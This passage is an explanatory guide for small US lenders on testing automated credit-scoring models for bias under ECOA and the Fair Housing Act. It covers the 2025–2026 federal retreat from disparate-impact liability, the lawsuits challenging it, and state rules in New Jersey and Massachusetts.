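# Testing Automated Credit Decisions for Bias: What US Regulators Ask and How Small Lenders Can Meet It

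## How automated credit decisions work and who supervises lenders

Fair lending testing checks whether a lender's decisions treat people differently, or turn out worse for them, because of race, sex, age or another characteristic that civil rights law protects. Two US federal laws prohibit this discrimination. The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing credit, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all types of credit. Both apply to a computer's score as much as to a loan officer's judgment, but neither prescribes a test for scoring models. Lenders have developed their own methods over several decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this testing, which they think is probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

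### From application to notice

Suppose a woman applies to her credit union for an $18,000 loan to buy a used car. She states her income, employer and housing costs. The credit union's software adds a report from one of the national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian or TransUnion), which lists her accounts, balances and late payments. It may also add her checking account history. The software then calculates a few ratios, such as her monthly debt payments to her income and the loan amount to the car's value.

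A scoring model then turns part of this data into a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Small lenders usually buy a general-purpose score such as FICO, while a large lender may build a model from its own past loans. The credit union compares the score with its cutoffs. It might approve everyone above 680, refuse everyone below 600 and send the rest to a loan officer, who can often override the software in either direction. The credit union also applies fixed rules, so an applicant with an excellent score can still fail because her debts take up too much of her income. If she passes, a rate sheet sets her interest rate, usually by score band.

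The last step is to notify the applicant of the outcome, which ECOA requires within 30 days of a completed application. If the lender denies the application, it sends her an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells her that she may ask for them.

A gap between groups can arise at any of these points. Even if a score treats men and women identically, outcomes can still differ if loan officers override it mostly for men, or if the rate sheet adds a charge that falls mostly on women.

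The older kind of scoring model is the scorecard, a table of points. To build one, a statistician takes several years of past loans, marks each as repaid or defaulted, and fits a logistic regression. This is an equation in which the logarithm of the odds of repayment equals a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here each x is a characteristic, each b is its weight, and the odds are the number of good loans to expect for every bad one. The statistician then rescales the result so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds. If a score of 600 stands for odds of 30 to 1, and 20 points double them, the formula is

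score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 30)

A score of 620 then means odds of 60 to 1, and 640 means 120 to 1. The expected default rate falls from about 3.2 percent at 600 to 0.8 percent at 640. The finished scorecard assigns points to each characteristic separately. Credit card balances below 30 percent of the limit might earn 55 points and balances above 80 percent only 15, regardless of who the applicant is or what else is in the file. Anyone with the scorecard can see where an applicant lost the most points.

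Machine-learning models do not use that fixed table. A common type in lending, gradient-boosted trees, consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The training program builds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and their outputs are added together. The effect of one fact about an applicant depends on the others. For example, six recent applications for credit might sharply lower the score of someone with a two-year credit history but barely change the score of someone with a twenty-year history.

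Such a model often ranks applicants more accurately than a scorecard because it can pick up combinations of inputs that a table of points leaves out. This flexibility makes it harder to explain why a particular applicant was rejected, and it lets inputs that look harmless individually closely track race or sex in combination. Scorecards can also produce wide gaps between groups, but staff can trace those gaps to particular lines on the card much more easily.

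### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The law distinguishes two ways a lender can discriminate. The first, disparate treatment, means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a loan officer might approve white applicants who fall five points short of the cutoff but refuse Black applicants with the same scores and similar files. This is disparate treatment if race made the difference, even if the officer feels no hostility. A lender also commits disparate treatment if it feeds race into its model, or if it chooses ZIP code as an input because ZIP code stands in for race.

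Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender did not choose to treat that group differently. For example, a bank might refuse all mortgages under $100,000 because small loans earn it little. The policy mentions no group, but if Black families in the area tend to buy cheaper homes, it might reject 20 of every 100 Black applicants and only 5 of every 100 white applicants.

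That disparity alone does not make the policy illegal. A disparate-impact claim goes through three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The challenger, who may be an applicant or a government agency, has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the gap. A difference in the bank's overall approval rates would not do. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the FHA in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, but it insisted on this causal link.
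2. **Business justification.** The bank then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. It might produce accounts showing that the fixed cost of making a mortgage exceeds what it earns on loans below $100,000.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative (LDA).** Even a justified practice fails if another one would serve the need about as well with a smaller gap. A $60,000 minimum combined with a modest flat fee might cover the same costs and turn away far fewer Black applicants. In court it is usually the challenger who must come up with the alternative.

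With a scoring model, the challenged practice is the model itself or one of its inputs, and lenders usually justify it by saying that it predicts default. The outcome then depends largely on the third step, because a developer can nearly always build another model that predicts about as well.

### What the statutes require

ECOA forbids discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the statute through Regulation B. According to the CFPB's web page for the rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, Regulation B covers both business and consumer credit, from the application and the standards of creditworthiness through servicing, collection and the closing of an account. It therefore applies to models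 that decide whose credit line to cut as well as models for new loans. An April 2026 amendment removed disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", from the rule, though Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently found it in the statute.

The FHA applies to loans for buying, building, improving or repairing a home, and to loans secured by a home. Its list of protected characteristics overlaps with ECOA's, but it adds disability and familial status (chiefly, having children under 18) and omits age and marital status. A mortgage lender has to satisfy both statutes.

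The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs credit information, not discrimination. A lender may obtain a credit report only for a purpose the act permits, such as deciding on an application. If the lender refuses credit because of something in the report, it must tell the applicant which bureau supplied the report, disclose any score it used, and explain the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate.

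Two other statutes are part of fair lending law but do not themselves ban discrimination. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to publish data on individual mortgage applications, which regulators and plaintiffs search for suspicious patterns. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to serve low- and moderate-income neighborhoods.

ECOA and the FHA apply to those who extend credit. Black and colleagues observe that a company that only sells credit scores falls outside the fair lending regime. A small lender is still responsible for the decisions it makes with a score, even though it may have had no part in designing the score and may know little about what goes into it.

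### Who examines whom

As well as responding to complaints, financial regulators carry out examinations, which are routine inspections of lenders that need no suspicion of wrongdoing. Most American civil rights law depends on complaints. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for instance, acts against an employer almost entirely after a worker has come forward. Examinations matter in automated lending because applicants seldom know how a scoring model treated anyone else, so complaints alone would reveal few cases of bias.

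Black and colleagues found that examinations had been the main reason for lenders' compliance work. Everyone they interviewed at an institution subject to the fair lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. Such units are probably less common than this suggests, because the researchers sought people with experience testing algorithms, partly through their own professional networks. The interviews are also weak evidence about credit unions where one compliance officer handles everything.

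Which agency examines a lender depends on its charter and size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the CFPB and authorized it to examine banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in total assets for compliance with ECOA and most other federal consumer finance law. Banks and credit unions with $10 billion or less must follow the same CFPB rules, but another agency checks whether they do.

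| Lender | Who examines for ECOA at $10 billion or less | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| National bank or federal savings association | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | CFPB |
| State-chartered bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve | CFPB |
| Other state-chartered bank with federal deposit insurance | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | CFPB |
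| Federal credit union | National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | CFPB |
| State-chartered credit union with federal insurance | State regulator; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce | CFPB |

Among lenders that are neither banks nor credit unions, the CFPB can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, along with the larger companies in certain other markets. States also license and examine many of these lenders. The FTC investigates particular companies and takes them to court, but it does not routinely examine lenders.

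The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC still examine even the largest banks for compliance with the FHA, because Dodd-Frank did not transfer that authority to the CFPB. State regulators also examine the banks they charter, often alternating with the federal agency. When a bank regulator has reason to believe that a lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination, ECOA requires the regulator to refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue.

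### How small the small lenders are

Very few institutions exceed the $10 billion threshold for CFPB examination. The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* counted 4,336 insured banks and savings institutions at the end of 2025, of which 152 had more than $10 billion in assets. Those 152 held about 86 percent of the industry's assets. Of the rest, 900 had between $1 billion and $10 billion, 2,712 had between $100 million and $1 billion, and 572 had less than $100 million. Mergers keep reducing the total, which was 4,238 in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC, 2026).

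A community bank is, roughly, a bank that takes deposits and makes ordinary loans within a limited area. The FDIC applies criteria from its 2012 study, which consider how and where a bank does business as well as its size. At the end of 2025, about 3,900 insured institutions, or 90 percent, met that definition. The most common size by far is $100 million to $1 billion in assets, and banks in that range averaged about $385 million.

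Credit unions are nonprofit cooperatives owned by their depositors, and most are much smaller. The NCUA's *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary* (2026) reports 4,250 federally insured credit unions on March 31, 2026, down from 4,411 a year earlier. The current total includes 2,672 with federal charters and 1,578 with state charters. Half of all federally insured credit unions had less than $66.1 million in assets, three-quarters had less than $275 million, and nine in ten had less than about $1.12 billion.

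The smallest credit unions, the 2,466 with under $100 million in assets, averaged around $30 million each. NCUA reports that this group earned 0.65 percent on its assets in early 2025 and 0.13 percent in early 2026, both at annual rates. For a credit union of average size in the group, that is a yearly profit of roughly $195,000 at the 2025 rate and $39,000 at the 2026 rate. Any spending on model testing has to come out of the same budget.

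### Which documents bind a lender

Much of what lenders know about testing comes from documents that differ widely in legal force. A statute such as ECOA binds every lender it covers, and only Congress can change it. Courts have final authority over what it means.

A rule such as Regulation B also has the force of law. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it adopts or amends a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it conflicts with the statute. ECOA protects lenders from liability for following a CFPB rule or official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later rejects it.

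Guidance consists of bulletins, policy statements, answers to common questions and examiner manuals. It tells lenders how an agency reads the law or what it regards as good practice, and the agency can usually withdraw it quickly. In 2021 the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the NCUA and the CFPB each adopted a rule confirming that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they will not bring enforcement actions against lenders for departing from it. Lenders have tended to follow it anyway, because their examiners will probably be familiar with it.

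An examination finding applies to one lender only. Examiners who see a weakness, such as a scoring model that nobody has checked for group differences, can direct management to fix it by a certain date. The finding is not a court judgment or a formal order, but a lender that ignores it risks a worse rating and eventually enforcement proceedings. Findings are also confidential, so a bank that has learned from its examiners what they want to see in a model test generally cannot show the finding to other banks.

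## Find out what federal regulators now expect on bias testing

Federal regulators have reversed their nearly fifty-year-old position that a neutral credit policy could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) through its effects alone. In 2025 the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA stopped examining for such disparate impact, and the CFPB removed it from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Disparate treatment is still illegal, and examiners still look for it. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits are asking courts to overturn the CFPB's change.

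### The effects test of 1977

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it reenacted the statute and added race, age and other characteristics. Neither version mentions disparate impact, which came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and certain test scores. These kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the jobs. A Senate committee cited *Griggs* in its 1976 report on ECOA and wrote that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

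The Federal Reserve Board wrote the ECOA rules until the CFPB took over in 2011. In January 1977, the Board added a footnote to Regulation B stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" for decisions about creditworthiness. The Board relied entirely on the committee reports, according to the CFPB notice that abolished the test, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

In a 1985 official comment, the Board explained the test using the same questions courts ask about disparity, business need and less discriminatory alternatives. It gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line, which might turn away more women than men but would probably be lawful if income demonstrably affected creditworthiness for that kind of credit. In another comment, the Board warned lenders that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could fail the same test.

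In 1994 the Department of Justice, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the NCUA and several bank regulators also recognized disparate impact under ECOA in a joint policy statement. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a nonprofit that is now suing the CFPB, cites this statement in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) as evidence of a settled federal view.

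### What examiners wanted before 2025

The effects test did not include a procedure for testing a model. The Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures, which the bank and credit union regulators issued in August 2009, deal mostly with disparate treatment. Examiners pick a loan product and a protected group, then compare the files of borderline applicants. If a bank refused a Black applicant whose debts took up 44 percent of her income and approved a white applicant at 46 percent, the examiner asks for an explanation.

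An appendix to the procedures covers automated underwriting and credit scoring. Its instructions are fairly specific about overrides, where loan officers might favor one group, but its only instruction to examiners on disparate impact in the scoring formula is to consult their agency's supervisory staff.

The most detailed federal advice on models came in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition released on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Examiners reviewed lenders that used credit scoring models, some built with machine learning. At credit card lenders, they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. According to the law firm newsletter Orrick InfoBytes (2025), the CFPB suggested that how the lenders developed or used their models might have contributed. The gaps appeared in underwriting and pricing,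 and examiners also judged the lenders' compliance systems deficient, according to WBK's *CFPB Issues Supervisory Highlights on Advanced Technologies*.

CFPB staff then used open-source debiasing software to produce alternative models that appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting about as well as the originals. Examiners told the lenders to test their models for disparate impact, search for less discriminatory alternatives and document the business need each model served. They also told the lenders to validate the reasons given in denial notices, a separate duty that remains in ECOA even though the CFPB has withdrawn its circulars on the subject.

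The CFPB repeated in the report that consumer protection law has no exception for advanced technology. *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a law firm's post on Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, remarked that nobody in the industry had, to the firm's knowledge, suggested one. The bigger problem for lenders was that the CFPB did not specify how large a gap was too large, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to shrink it. It also did not name the lenders or publish approval rates, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were. The CFPB did not give these instructions to any community bank below the $10 billion threshold for its examinations.

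### The executive order and the examination changes

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact provisions and to review their pending investigations and regulations, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *In Response to President Trump's Executive Order, the OCC Removes Disparate Impact* (2025) explains. The order binds federal agencies, but it cannot amend ECOA or the FHA, and it gives a lender no defense if an applicant sues.

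On July 14, 2025, the OCC announced in Bulletin 2025-16, *Fair Lending* (2025), that it had removed disparate impact from the fair lending booklet of its examiners' handbook and had told examiners to stop examining for it. Examiners may not even request or review a bank's own analysis of its disparate-impact risk, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *OCC removes reference to disparate impact for examiners* (2025). A national bank that still tests its model therefore gets no credit for this in an examination, but it also has less reason to fear that examiners will use the results against it.

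The FDIC and the NCUA made the same change in 2025. Senators objected in a Senate Banking Committee letter to all three agencies, arguing that lending discrimination often goes undetected unless someone independent analyzes a lender's decisions. They credited the agencies' old compliance requirements with uncovering most cases of discriminatory conduct. The senators did not address the letter to the Federal Reserve. A state bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System should ask its examiners what they now expect.

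Examiners can still compare files, question overrides and ask why a lender chose a particular input. A lender that has dropped all fair lending work because of these changes has misread them.

### The CFPB's reading of ECOA

The CFPB proposed its amendment to Regulation B on November 13, 2025, and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Orrick InfoBytes' *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (2025) describes the letter from 21 state attorneys general who were among the opponents. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026. Besides removing disparate impact, the rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

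Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The CFPB also deleted the 1985 explanation of the test and the warning about neutral factors in credit scoring systems.

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA's wording does not refer to the results of a lender's actions. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case that allowed disparate-impact claims under the FHA, the Supreme Court looked for text about "the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of actors". The FHA forbids landlords and sellers to refuse someone a home or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and those words describe a result. The ECOA wording in question makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other listed characteristics.

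Its best precedent is probably *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case on age discrimination at work. The age discrimination statute has two neighboring prohibitions. The first forbids employers to limit or classify workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" them because of age, and a plurality of the Supreme Court found that it covers disparate impact. The second is a plain ban on discriminating because of age, much like the one in ECOA. Both the plurality and the justices who disagreed with it about the first prohibition read the second as covering only disparate treatment.

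Opponents have a strong reply in the FHA. Section 805, which covers mortgage lending, also bans discrimination without mentioning results, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact. It is hard to see why a similar ban on discrimination in all lending would not cover it too.

The CFPB answers that the Court said very little about section 805 and mostly cited an older case, *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979). In that case, a school funding statute had a phrase about disproportionate results right next to the plain ban, so the Court read the two together. The CFPB also points out that section 805 exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and other protected characteristics. An appraiser who marks down a house because of the local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless neutral practices could be illegal. ECOA's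 exemptions are different. One lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age, which would otherwise be disparate treatment.

This answer is reasonable, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it wrote section 805. The agency therefore relies on what a later Congress understood about the FHA, while giving little weight to what later Congresses understood about ECOA. The agency's defenders could reply that the exemption is at least part of the enacted text.

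Two other textual arguments against the rule seem weaker. NFHA points out that the Court used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that Congress put the same phrase into ECOA three years later. But the phrase is common, and the Court also used "because of" in *Griggs*. Commenters also noted that ECOA tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks this may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler explanation is that ECOA allows punitive damages for breaches of its notice requirements, and a lender can easily miss a deadline by accident.

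### The legislative history and the appellate cases

The 1976 Senate report is the clearest evidence against the CFPB, because the committee directly mentioned effects and *Griggs*. The CFPB accepts that the report supports disparate impact but considers it insufficient without matching words in the statute. Some of the rule's supporters added that the report came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination, but Congress reenacted all of ECOA in 1976 when it already had the report, which weakens their argument.

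Opponents also cite what Congress did later. NFHA describes bills from 1995 and 1997 that would have barred the use of statistics on disparate impact without further evidence of intent to discriminate. Neither passed, and Congress left the ban on discrimination unchanged when it amended other parts of ECOA. The CFPB sees little, if any, evidence in those amendments that Congress approved of how lower courts read the statute, and it quotes a Supreme Court warning against reading approval into inaction. It contrasts ECOA with the FHA, which Congress amended after all nine federal appeals courts that had considered disparate impact had accepted it.

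Far fewer appeals courts have considered disparate impact under ECOA:

| Case | Court | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Miller v. American Express* (1982) | Ninth Circuit | Found that ECOA covers disparate impact |
| *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) | Fifth Circuit | Found the same, though the Supreme Court vacated the decision on other grounds |
| *Midkiff v. Adams County Regional Water District* (2005) | Sixth Circuit | Assumed it without deciding |
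| *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006) | D.C. Circuit | Assumed it without deciding, but noted that ECOA lacks words about effects |

In *Miller*, American Express canceled a widow's card under a policy of ending supplementary accounts when the main cardholder died. She won without having to prove that the company meant to discriminate. Black and colleagues are right that the courts have been consistent, but the CFPB fairly points out that none of these decisions analyzes the text of ECOA closely. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

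Courts will not simply defer to the CFPB either. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. One trade group that supported removing the effects test therefore urged the CFPB to delete the old sentence without replacing it. The agency declined because it wanted to correct its earlier statement that ECOA covers disparate impact.

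The two sides also disagree about what disparate-impact liability does in practice. The CFPB worries that it leads lenders to avoid policies that would expand credit, or to balance outcomes by race, which the agency thinks may be unconstitutional. Commenters replied that the CFPB had given no examples. They also argued that approving one borrower does not require refusing another, unlike university admissions, where places are limited. Many thought disparate impact was especially important for AI models, since nobody may have intended a model's results. The CFPB answered that liability could burden AI developers and hinder the use of their models to expand credit. It wrote that, in any case, leaving neutral policies alone was "a choice of Congress".

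### What the rule leaves open about proxies

The word "proxy" has two meanings in fair lending. It can mean an input that stands in for a protected characteristic, as ZIP code can for race. It can also mean an estimate of an applicant's race, usually based on surname and address. Lenders need these estimates for testing because most are not allowed to ask applicants their race.

Using an input as a stand-in for race can still be disparate treatment. Under the new official comment to Regulation B, a neutral criterion is illegal if it functions as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A lender that adds ZIP code to its model to get fewer Hispanic borrowers violates this rule. Adding ZIP code only to improve predictions does not, even if the model then rejects more Hispanic applicants.

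Many real cases would fall between these two. A credit union might find that ZIP code barely improves its model but doubles the gap between groups, and keep using ZIP code anyway. That would not prove intent, but a plaintiff would show the test results to a court. One industry commenter told the CFPB that some parts of a disparate-impact case could also serve as evidence of disparate treatment.

Because the rule uses the word "advantaging," a lender that picks its inputs in order to approve more applicants of one race now risks breaking it. It is unclear whether the same applies to a lender that chooses the model with the smaller gap when two models are equally accurate.

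Several commenters who supported the rule asked whether lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. They pointed out that lenders remain subject to other laws that recognize disparate impact. The CFPB did not answer the question, writing that the guidance needed would be "too nuanced and detailed to be appropriate for inclusion in a regulation" and that it had "neither the authority nor expertise" to tell lenders how to comply with other laws. It also left the courts to decide whether statistical gaps alone can prove disparate treatment.

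The new text does not prohibit these estimates. Calculating approval rates by estimated race does not treat any applicant differently. The legal risk comes mainly from what the lender does with the results.

### The two lawsuits

NFHA sued the CFPB in the federal district court for the District of Columbia on May 27, 2026. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California coalition of more than 300 community organizations and public agencies, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders with fair lending compliance. The companies say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their claim is some evidence that the rule is reducing testing.

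The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread ECOA, failed to justify abandoning a fifty-year-old position, and ignored the evidence in its cost-benefit analysis. Several of their claims don't concern disparate impact. According to NFHA, the CFPB skipped a required consultation with small businesses and allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving. The CFPB said in the rule that the number and detail of the comments showed that people had enough time. The plaintiffs also say that Russell Vought has no lawful authority to run the agency. If they win on one of these grounds, the court could strike down the rule without deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

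The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm blog, reports that Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case on written motions, with the last brief due on January 12, 2027. The blog says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29, 2026, in the federal district court for Massachusetts. They challenge the same three changes, which concern disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). None of the four appellate decisions binds the Massachusetts court, because they all come from other circuits. Neither lawsuit had produced a reported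 ruling on the rule by early December 2026.

A lender that stops testing now could face questions about that decision later, because applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA. The lender would probably invoke the protection for those that follow a CFPB rule in good faith. That defense may not work, because the new text contains no specific instructions for lenders to follow, and it would not help against a claim under the FHA.

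### Mortgages and HUD's rule

The CFPB has no power to change the FHA, and *Inclusive Communities* remains binding. A mortgage lender can therefore still face a disparate-impact claim over its scoring model.

HUD put the three-step standard, which most courts already used, into a regulation in 2013. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, it adopted a version more favorable to defendants. That version included a defense for policies that predict an outcome, as a credit score does. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect, and HUD (2023) then reinstated the 2013 standard.

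On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove the regulation. The department would not replace it and says that courts should interpret disparate impact under the FHA, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC). The 2023 regulation stays in force until a final rule takes effect, so a mortgage lender should check the Federal Register before relying on the regulation. Without it, applicants could still sue, but they and their lenders would be less certain about details such as who must prove that a better alternative exists.

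In enforcing the FHA, HUD now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports. A bank could therefore pass every federal examination with a mortgage model that a private plaintiff could successfully challenge. State officials may also act. Fourteen attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights law in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

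### Where each requirement stands in December 2026

| Requirement or document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA's ban on disparate treatment, including intentional use of proxies | 1974, expanded 1976; current comment on proxies in effect since July 21, 2026 | Binding on all lenders |
| Effects test in Regulation B | January 6, 1977, to July 21, 2026 | Withdrawn; two lawsuits seek to restore it |
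| Disparate impact under ECOA itself | No Supreme Court decision | Contested |
| Interagency examination procedures | August 2009 | Guidance; the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA no longer examine for disparate impact |
| CFPB *Supervisory Highlights* on scoring models | January 17, 2025 | Never binding; the advice on disparate impact conflicts with the CFPB's current rule |
| Executive Order 14281 | April 23, 2025 | Binding on federal agencies only |
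| OCC Bulletin 2025-16 | July 14, 2025 | In effect for OCC examinations |
| FDIC and NCUA examination changes | 2025 | In effect for FDIC and NCUA examinations |
| CFPB amendment to Regulation B | April 22, 2026; effective July 21, 2026 | Binding, but under challenge in both lawsuits |
| Estimating race to check compliance | CFPB declined to give guidance on April 22, 2026 | Not prohibited by the amendment, but without explicit CFPB approval |
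| Disparate impact under the FHA | Supreme Court decision of June 25, 2015 | Binding on mortgage lenders |
| HUD's disparate-impact regulation | Reinstated March 31, 2023 | Contested; HUD proposed removal on January 14, 2026, and the regulation stays in force until a final rule takes effect |

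## Check which state laws and private claims still require testing

The CFPB's 2026 change to Regulation B does not affect state law. New Jersey allows disparate-impact claims over loans of any kind, and Illinois will allow them from January 1, 2027. Massachusetts required one lender to test its models as part of a settlement. Borrowers can also sue under the federal statutes without waiting for an agency to act. Few of these laws directly require testing, but a lender that has never tested its model will have little evidence to offer if a court asks about it.

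### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination applies to lenders making loans "for whatever purpose, whether secured by residential real estate or not", as Jaworski and Bernstein (2026) point out in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*. State courts have long accepted disparate-impact claims under the law. On December 15, 2025, the state put the standard into a regulation, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). The regulation covers lending institutions and sets no minimum size.

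A practice violates the rule if it "actually or predictably" has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve that interest. Because of the word "predictably", an applicant can challenge a cutoff that the lender has approved but not yet applied.

For mortgages and other housing loans, the lender has the heavier burden of proof. Once the applicant has shown a disparity, the lender must prove both that its practice is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Under the FHA, the challenger usually has to identify the alternative. Jaworski and Bernstein call the lender's task proving a negative, but the rule allows a lender to describe the options it considered and explain its choice. A bank could do this if, for example, it had compared three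 scoring models and kept its notes.

In New Jersey, a less discriminatory alternative does not have to work as well as the lender's current practice. The state's first draft required it to be "equally effective", but the Division on Civil Rights dropped those words after the state's ACLU and bar association objected. The Division explained that an alternative might be somewhat more costly or less efficient.

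The rule is less clear about car loans and credit cards. For employment, public accommodations and contracting, it uses a separate three-step process in which the complainant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The rule doesn't mention credit unrelated to housing under either this process or the stricter one for housing. Jaworski and Bernstein read the three-step process as covering everything outside housing. They are probably right, since the state declined to extend the stricter process without a court precedent.

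The text also mentions automated tools only in its employment provisions, but when the Division adopted the rule, it wrote that the rule applies to these tools in every context the statute covers. A lender that relies on a vendor's score must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the score complies, and it may still be liable if those steps fail. The rule does not yet define these steps. The Division's nonbinding guidance from January 2025 recommends testing tools before and after deployment. Under that guidance, whether a lender tested its tool or evaluated alternatives can count as evidence in a dispute over less discriminatory alternatives.

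### The mortgage lenders' challenge

The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), the industry's national trade group, sued in federal court in New Jersey on September 3, 2026, to halt the state's disparate-impact rules. Its lawyers call them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The state's press release, published by InsiderNJ as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*, describes them as the most comprehensive state-level disparate-impact regulations in the country.

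The MBA claims that New Jersey's disparate-impact rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides the rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The rule lets a complainant use national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicant data, and it does not require a large or statistically significant gap between groups. The MBA says this discards the limits that the Supreme Court set in *Inclusive Communities*. It also objects to making lenders disprove less discriminatory alternatives. It argues that together these provisions push lenders to consider race in credit decisions, which ECOA and the FHA forbid.

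The Division had answered similar objections when it adopted the rule. It said a complainant must identify the practice that causes a disparity, so a statistical gap alone is not enough. That requirement addresses causation, but the rule sets no minimum size for the gap. On the burden of proof, the Division cited a 2004 state appellate decision and noted that lenders have information about their pricing and policies that applicants lack. It added that states may protect people more than federal law does.

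The MBA also objected to a provision that says a practice can be justified if it increases access for an underserved group. The Division replied that whether this justification applies depends on the facts of each case, and that it does not excuse intentional discrimination.

The MBA's argument about race is strongest against a lender that adjusts its approvals to equalize results. It is weaker against a lender that drops an input adding almost nothing to accuracy, because that lender still ignores race when deciding each application. Even so, Regulation B's new language about "advantaging" people may help the MBA's argument.

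No judge had ruled when Romero reported the case. The MBA wants the court to block the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending. Until a court does so, lenders in New Jersey have to comply.

### The Earnest settlement in Massachusetts

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the share of a college's borrowers who default on their student loans, so an applicant could lose points because other borrowers from the same college had defaulted. The office alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

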